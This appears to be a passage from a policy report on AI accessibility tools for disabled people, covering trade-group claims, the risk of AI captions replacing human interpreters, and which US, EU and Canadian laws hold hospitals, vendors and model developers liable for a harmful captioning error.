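Trade groups' public material often describes only the accessibility benefits of AI. NetChoice, which represents internet companies, published *The Transformative Power of AI* (Foster, 2026) during International Week of the Deaf in September. The article presents AI as giving deaf and hard-of-hearing Americans new ways to connect, and begins with an estimate that 466 million people worldwide have disabling hearing loss. That estimate covers everyone who might benefit, so it doesn't show how many people do. NetChoice also lists more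 than 20 lawsuits it has brought, most of them against states. Its article may make readers more sympathetic to the industry, but a general benefit is not evidence against any particular law.

The Consumer Technology Association's paper of June 2026 is more substantial. Three disability organisations, Access Living, Disability Belongs and CommunicationFIRST, interviewed disabled people about their use of AI, and Disability Belongs also surveyed 406 people. The association's vice-president for regulatory affairs was among the contributors, but the paper does not argue for or against a law.

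In one example, wide deployment was part of the benefit. A hard-of-hearing pharmacist's employer gave all its clinicians an AI tool that transcribed conversations with patients. Because everyone used it, she no longer had to ask for special equipment. This is a good argument against restricting accessibility tools to disabled people. But the tool also records patients, so the employer would still need to check whether they had agreed and whether it could delete the recordings.

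The paper also reports complaints that an advertisement would leave out. People with cognitive disabilities described AI suddenly appearing in their medical care, with no way to opt out and sometimes no way to reach a person. One blind interviewee wanted her glasses to warn her about snow and ice. The paper is good evidence that AI can help disabled people, but it is weak evidence of how many it helps, because most interviewees had jobs and already used AI.

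There seems to be little public evidence that disabled people's organisations back these trade groups' positions on regulation. The three partners helped document disabled people's experiences, which does not commit them to the association's lobbying. On some questions, disabled people's organisations have asked for more oversight. Deaf groups petitioned for measurable standards for television captions, and the National Federation of the Blind supported the FTC's order against accessiBe. Neither example is evidence of these groups' views on a general AI law.

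Some people who use augmentative and alternative communication (AAC) devices control them with facial recognition because they cannot easily use their hands, according to the Consumer Technology Association. A ban on all facial recognition could cut off their speech, so they might well oppose it. Lawmakers could prevent this harm by exempting devices that respond only to their owner's face.

Companies also take their case directly to officials. Meta (2026) brought policymakers in Singapore together with blind people and developers to see what its glasses could do. An official who watches a blind man use the glasses to read his mail learns about a real and important benefit, but the demonstration doesn't help her decide whether the glasses should also identify the people he passes in the street.

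### When the claim replaces a human service

The most serious objection to accessibility claims is that organisations can use a benefit to some disabled people as a reason to withdraw human help from others. A deaf business owner in the Consumer Technology Association's paper, who has five employees, uses AI transcripts of meetings because interpreters would cost too much, so AI gives him access he would not otherwise have. A hospital or broadcaster with a far larger budget could cite the same benefit to justify cutting interpreters or captioners. The government made a similar argument about captions when it stopped providing interpreters at White House briefings.

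The business owner does not want AI to replace interpreters everywhere. He is wary of signing avatars and says AI is "nowhere close" to fluent signing. His hospital's video appointments have no captions and show only two people on the screen, so he has to choose between seeing his doctor and his interpreter. Adding a third video window would solve this problem and let him keep his human interpreter, but a hospital manager might instead take it as a reason to buy an AI one.

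## Which laws and checks hold sellers and deployers to account?

US law puts most of the responsibility on the organisation that deploys an assistive AI system. A patient who gets a wrong caption in a medical appointment can bring a claim against the hospital, but has a much weaker one against the company that sold the captions. From 9 December 2026, new EU product liability rules make it easier to sue software makers, though only for certain kinds of damage.

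### One wrong word

Suppose a deaf woman sees a surgeon before an operation. A tablet on the desk shows live captions from a vendor's product, which runs on another company's speech recognition model. The surgeon says, "Stop your blood thinner five days before." The caption reads "nine days", which looks just as plausible, so she stops four days too early and has a stroke.

Each organisation could blame another. The hospital bought captions from a specialist vendor, the vendor relied on the developer's model, and the developer never knew that anyone was using the model to discuss blood thinners.

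### The hospital's duty to communicate

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) requires hospitals to communicate effectively with deaf patients. Almost every hospital also receives federal money, so it must also follow the rules under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. One of these rules, *Effective communication for individuals with disabilities* (eCFR), requires hospitals to take appropriate steps to make communication with disabled patients "as effective as" communication with others. They must provide the necessary aids free of charge, in good time, and in a way that protects the patient's privacy and independence.

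These rules do not ban AI captions. The eCFR's definition of aids includes real-time captioning and does not require a person to produce it. The Department of Justice's *Effective Communication*, a guide to the ADA, describes real-time captioning as the work of a transcriber typing into a computer. But this description does not require a transcriber, so a hospital could argue that AI captions qualify if they work.

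Whether a communication aid works depends on the conversation. Corada, a website that reproduces accessibility rules, gives the Justice Department's example of a deaf person who may need an interpreter to discuss surgery or the dose of a medicine, but only written notes to buy something in the hospital gift shop. The National Association of the Deaf's *Health Care Providers* (2020) proposes judging an aid by whether the provider could communicate with the patient as thoroughly as with a hearing person.

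The National Association of the Deaf's *Parole and Probation* (2020) called voice recognition too inaccurate for effective communication unless a trained professional used it. The technology has improved since then, but the viewers who rated AI captions favourably in the Gallaudet study were watching short television clips and did not have to act on medical instructions.

AI captions could probably satisfy the duty when a patient who reads English easily asks to use them while scheduling her next appointment. They are much harder to justify as the only aid in a discussion of surgery, and they would not work for a patient who signs and reads little English. No US court appears to have ruled on whether automatic captions alone are enough in a medical appointment.

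A single wrong word in the captions would not necessarily put the hospital in breach. The hospital could argue that the captions were generally good and that the surgeon also gave the patient written instructions. That would be a reasonable defence, because the instructions would have given her a way to catch the mistake, as would asking her to repeat the plan back.

Patients with limited English have a more explicit right to accuracy than disabled patients do. The eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* requires language help to be accurate and a qualified human translator to review any machine translation of critical text. If the hospital used software to translate its surgery instructions into Spanish, a translator would have to check "five days" before the patient relied on it. The rule on communicating with disabled patients doesn't mention accuracy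 or human review.

The difference is partly practical, since nobody can review a live caption before the patient reads it. But regulators could require a human captioner for the same critical conversations, or at least a written summary that a person has checked.

### What the patient can claim, and from whom

The woman's case against the hospital would be stronger if she had asked for a human captioner and the hospital had refused. According to Corada's *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability in State and Local Government Services*, public bodies must give "primary consideration" to a disabled person's request. The section 1557 rule extends this standard to private hospitals that receive federal health money. A hospital can still choose another method if it can show the method is effective.

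She could complain to the civil rights office of the Department of Health and Human Services. The department's *Enforcement Success Stories Involving Persons who are Deaf or Hard of Hearing* describes a complaint alleging that a Kansas hospital had failed to provide an interpreter for a deaf surgical patient. After the office investigated, the hospital voluntarily revised its policy, which may help future patients more than the one who complained.

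A lawsuit might not bring her much either. If she sues a private hospital under the ADA, the court can order it to change its practices but cannot award her compensation. Other federal disability laws allow damages, but usually only if she can show intentional discrimination. The Supreme Court narrowed those damages in *Cummings v. Premier Rehab Keller* (2022), ruling that a deaf and legally blind woman could not recover damages for emotional distress after a physical therapy clinic refused her an interpreter. For the stroke itself, a negligence claim under state law may be the patient's best option.

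| | Possible claim in the US | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Civil rights complaint, disability lawsuit, negligence | One wrong caption may not prove a breach, and federal damages are limited |
| Captioning vendor | Negligence or a product claim under state law | The duty of effective communication normally falls on the hospital |
| Model developer | The same, but harder to prove | The patient may not know which model the vendor used |

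US courts have not settled whether software counts as a product, let alone whether the words it generates do. The FTC can act against a vendor that advertises false accuracy figures, as it did over accessiBe's claims, but not on the patient's behalf. The hospital may have a contract that lets it recover money from the vendor, but the patient is not a party to that contract and would probably never see it.

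She also has to prove what the surgeon said. If the hospital or vendor deletes the audio for privacy reasons, the incorrect caption may be the only record, or there may be no record at all. Keeping a recording would help her claim but could expose a private conversation. The hospital could let patients decide whether to keep the recording, and give each of them a copy of the transcript.

Federal rules require hospitals to try to reduce the risk of discrimination from AI tools that support decisions about patient care, and separate requirements apply to developers of health software, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. Captions probably fall outside these rules because they report a surgeon's decision rather than help make it.

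### The US website rule, delayed by a year

In 2024 the Justice Department adopted a rule requiring state and local governments to make their websites and apps meet WCAG 2.1 at level AA. The rule covers public hospitals, universities and schools, and applies to material contractors supply for them. *The Week's News in Access Information*, from Access Information News, reports that the rule still stood in mid-March 2026 but that officials were reviewing an unpublished change to it.

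On 20 April 2026, four days before the first ADA Title II compliance deadline, the Department of Justice delayed it. The department's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) gives governments serving 50,000 or more people until 26 April 2027, and smaller governments and special districts until 26 April 2028. The technical standard is unchanged. The law firm Reed Smith reports that the department has signalled a further review, so the rule could still change. In early November, *Extended ADA Title II deadline demands a focus on procurement* (Sims, 2026) treated the new dates as still in force and called the timeline tight.

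AI was among the reasons for the delay. In 2024 the department justified the original deadlines partly by pointing to better technology for making content accessible, but it now concedes that generative AI "does not yet reliably automate the remediation of inaccessible content at scale". It also notes that governments are using AI to produce new content that may be inaccessible, and cites a survey in which 60% of responding counties used generative AI at least monthly. This is a good reason to expect compliance to take more work, but also to hurry, because the backlog may grow during the extra year.

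The National Federation of the Blind had opposed any delay to the rule. It argued that the rule was already a compromise after 14 years of consideration, and that governments could plead undue burden if a particular fix was too expensive. The Department of Justice replied that having a defence would not spare governments the cost of a lawsuit. The department also acknowledged that disabled people might have to request accessible documents and wait for them.

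On 7 May, again four days before a deadline, HHS announced a similar delay for health providers and others that receive its funding (HHS, 2026). According to LeadingAge, an association of care providers for older people, organisations with 15 or more employees now have until 11 May 2027, and smaller ones until 10 May 2028. The American Association of People with Disabilities opposed the extension in a statement published five days after the announcement (AAPD, 2026). Disability Scoop's *Feds To Reconsider Rule Barring Disability Discrimination In Healthcare* (2026) reports that more changes are likely.

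Neither delay affects the duty to communicate effectively in an appointment. The website rules would not have prevented the wrong caption. WCAG 2.1 requires captions on live video, but according to its guidance, this requirement was meant for broadcasts, not two-way calls. The rules would help the woman book her appointment and read her instructions afterwards.

Advocates have reason to worry about enforcement more generally, because a patient who relies on a federal agency to pursue her complaint depends on that agency's priorities. In August 2026, HHS asked a court to strike language from another disability rule, which directed states to favour care in the community over institutions, according to News From The States' *After states sue, Trump administration walks away from disability rights enforcement* (2026).

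### Three European laws

Since 28 June 2025, the European Accessibility Act has applied to listed products and services, including computers, smartphones, e-readers, ticket machines, consumer banking, e-books and online shops. Health care is not on the list, so the act would normally not cover the hospital's captions. The act also exempts the smallest service companies, and others can argue that complying would be a disproportionate burden.

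For the products it covers, the act mainly concerns whether disabled people can operate them, for example with a screen reader. It does not set an error rate for AI. Services that give access to television must pass on subtitles in full and in time with the sound, but the words in them may still be wrong. Compliance also seems poor so far. Access Information News reports a Dutch regulator's finding that about six in ten major webshops were inaccessible despite new legal duties.

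The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to meet EU accessibility requirements. Under a July 2026 amendment, the main duties start on 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as hiring, education and access to public benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Captioning and image description are not listed uses. The accessibility duty will therefore help a blind person taking an AI-scored job test more than the same person using an AI description app.

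The new Product Liability Directive is the most useful of the three laws for an injured patient. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The patient has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the vendor was careless. If she can show that her claim is plausible, a court can order the vendor to disclose evidence. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

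The model's developer could also be liable under the directive as the maker of a defective component. If the vendor is outside the EU, a claimant can sue its importer or authorised representative. A company cannot use its terms of service to exclude this liability.

Under the directive, courts judge whether a product is defective by the safety people are entitled to expect, taking into account how the seller presents it and the needs of its intended users. An advertisement promising reliable captions for deaf patients could therefore count against a vendor. But the directive covers only death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, so a patient who only missed a day's work because of a wrong caption would have no claim.

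The directive treats software as a product, but does not treat information as one. In 2021, under the previous directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that printing bad advice about how long to leave grated horseradish on the skin did not make a newspaper a defective product. A vendor might argue that a wrong caption is likewise just bad information. The patient would reply that the software malfunctioned, since its only purpose was to reproduce what the surgeon said. Her argument seems better, but no court has tested it under the new rules.

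| Tool | European Accessibility Act | High-risk under the AI Act | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI captions in a hospital | Normally no | Normally no | Yes, if an error causes covered damage |
| Captioning or image description app sold online | The online sale is covered, the app's accuracy is not | Normally no | Yes, unless it is free open-source software from outside commercial activity |
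| Sign language translation built into a phone | The phone must be accessible, but the act sets no accuracy level for translations | Normally no | Yes, on the same terms |
| Communication aid that speaks typed text | Not listed as such | Normally no | Yes, on the same terms |
| AI hearing aid | Not listed | Possibly, as a medical device | Yes, on the same terms |
| Overlay on a webshop | The shop must be accessible, with or without an overlay | Normally no | Yes in principle, but it will rarely cause covered damage |

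### The UN convention and Canada's AI standard

The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities binds governments rather than companies. Article 4(3) requires governments to consult disabled people closely, through their representative organisations, on laws and policies that affect them. Article 9 requires governments to work to make information and communications accessible, including services that private companies offer to the public. It also calls for professional sign language interpreters, and for designers to consider accessibility early, when it costs least.

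The EU and Canada are parties to the convention. The United States signed it in 2009 but never ratified it, so the American patient cannot rely on it. Even in a country that has ratified it, she could not normally use it to sue a captioning company. The convention is mostly useful for lobbying, because a disabled people's organisation can cite Article 4(3) if a health ministry buys AI interpreting without consulting it.

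Accessibility Standards Canada, a federal body, published a more detailed document in 2025, CAN-ASC-6.2, a standard on accessible and equitable AI. Organisations that follow it must involve disabled people throughout an AI system's life, from planning to withdrawal. They must also assess its effects on disabled people, tell people when they are using AI, handle complaints, offer an equivalent alternative and be ready to stop a system that does harm. The standard also calls for AI to be as accurate and reliable for disabled people as for others.

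A hospital that followed the standard would have had to check the captions with deaf patients and offer the woman another way to communicate. But it is voluntary unless the government writes it into regulations, which does not appear to have happened. Canada's federal accessibility law mainly covers federal bodies and industries such as banking and telecommunications, and most hospitals answer to the provinces. A hospital could still choose to require the standard in its contracts.

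### Checks that do not need a lawsuit

Procurement is the easiest place to start, because a large buyer can demand what no law requires. Section 508 of the US Rehabilitation Act requires federal agencies to buy accessible technology. Sellers usually respond with a standard form on which they report how well their own product meets the technical criteria. The form covers things like keyboard access rather than the accuracy of captions. A hospital's contract could also set a maximum error rate on recordings of its own consultations, give the hospital access to the test results, and make the seller pay for harm caused by errors above that rate.

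To set such a limit, the hospital would need error rates for different groups of disabled people. Researchers sometimes publish them, as Alsayegh and Masood did for mild, moderate and severe dysarthria. No major seller of AI captions seems to publish them regularly for its own product. The hospital would learn little from an average across all users about a patient whose own speech the software also has to transcribe.

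Incident reporting rules usually do not cover captioning apps. In the United States, hearing aid makers must report deaths and serious injuries to the Food and Drug Administration because hearing aids are medical devices, but captioning apps usually are not. The AI Incident Database collects reports about any kind of AI, including Michigan's MiDAS system, which wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of benefit fraud. The database is voluntary and relies heavily on news coverage, so it would probably miss a captioning error during a medical appointment. The AI Act requires serious incidents to be reported only for high-risk systems and the most powerful general-purpose models, so the requirement would normally not apply to a captioning product built on an ordinary speech recogniser.

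New York City requires independent bias audits of automated hiring tools. Those audits compare results by sex, race and ethnicity but not by disability, so a tool could pass while rejecting every applicant with a speech disability. Ofcom's sampling of British television comes closest to an independent check on captions, because the regulator picks the programmes. Captions in hospitals do not seem to have an equivalent.

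A guaranteed human alternative would have helped the woman most directly. Air travellers in the United States can decline face recognition at security checkpoints and ask for another form of screening. A deaf patient can request a human captioner, but the hospital may offer something else that it considers effective. No US rule appears to guarantee that a patient who notices a problem with AI captions halfway through an appointment can switch to a human captioner.

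### The March 2025 recommendations

Aboulafia and Claypool (2025) make the fullest American proposals in *Building A Disability-Inclusive AI Ecosystem*, a joint report by the Center for Democracy & Technology and the American Association of People with Disabilities. They want hospitals to audit AI tools for their effects on disabled people before using them, and HHS to consider requiring further audits afterwards. They also want agencies that decide on benefits to publish their test results, introduce systems in stages and monitor vendors after awarding a contract. They argue that employers should tell applicants when they use AI, and that disabled workers should be able to opt out of tools that cannot be made accessible to them.

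The report's discussion of assistive technology focuses on privacy. It says developers should collect only the data they need and explain their policies in plain language. It also warns that AI captions can be significantly less accurate than human ones, but does not propose a maximum error rate or say who should pay when a caption causes harm.

Aboulafia and Claypool also say healthcare providers should never adopt AI specifically to replace human providers. This safeguard is sensible, but it does not clearly protect interpreters and captioners, whom a hospital might class as support staff. Aboulafia and Claypool advise patients to check their medical records for AI mistakes, citing an Associated Press report on software that had transcribed nearly seven million medical visits and was known to invent material. The advice is sound, but it gives patients more unpaid work.

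Some of the report's federal proposals soon became outdated because they relied on two White House memos that the administration replaced in April 2025. The memos had required agencies to manage the risks of AI and offer opt-outs. State governments and hospitals can still adopt the recommendations.

### Objections about cost and innovation

No AI company appears to have published a detailed reply to the March 2025 report. The best-documented American objections to accessibility rules come from the organisations that have to comply. The Department of Justice cites colleges and school districts that lacked money and staff for the website rule. The Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy thought the department had underestimated the cost, and wanted small governments exempted or given more time. One schools' association feared its members would rush into superficial compliance.

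In Europe, companies have objected more directly. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 firms, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked the EU to pause the AI Act's main duties for two years. They argued that unclear and overlapping rules would make Europe less competitive. The 2026 amendment gave them much of the delay they wanted.

Cost is a reasonable objection to audits for small organisations. An audit that a hospital chain could easily afford could take a large part of a small communication-aid company's budget, and that company may serve its users better than a larger rival. But when a hospital skips the audit, some of the burden shifts to patients, who have to check captions themselves or suffer the consequences of errors.

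Companies also have a point that a rule can hinder innovation when it specifies a method. If the FCC had required human captioners for all television in 2020, it would have shut out AI captions as good as those in the Gallaudet study. A rule based on results would avoid this problem, but someone has to measure the results. Several hospitals could share the cost of testing captioning products once, on realistic consultations with deaf patients, and publish what they found.
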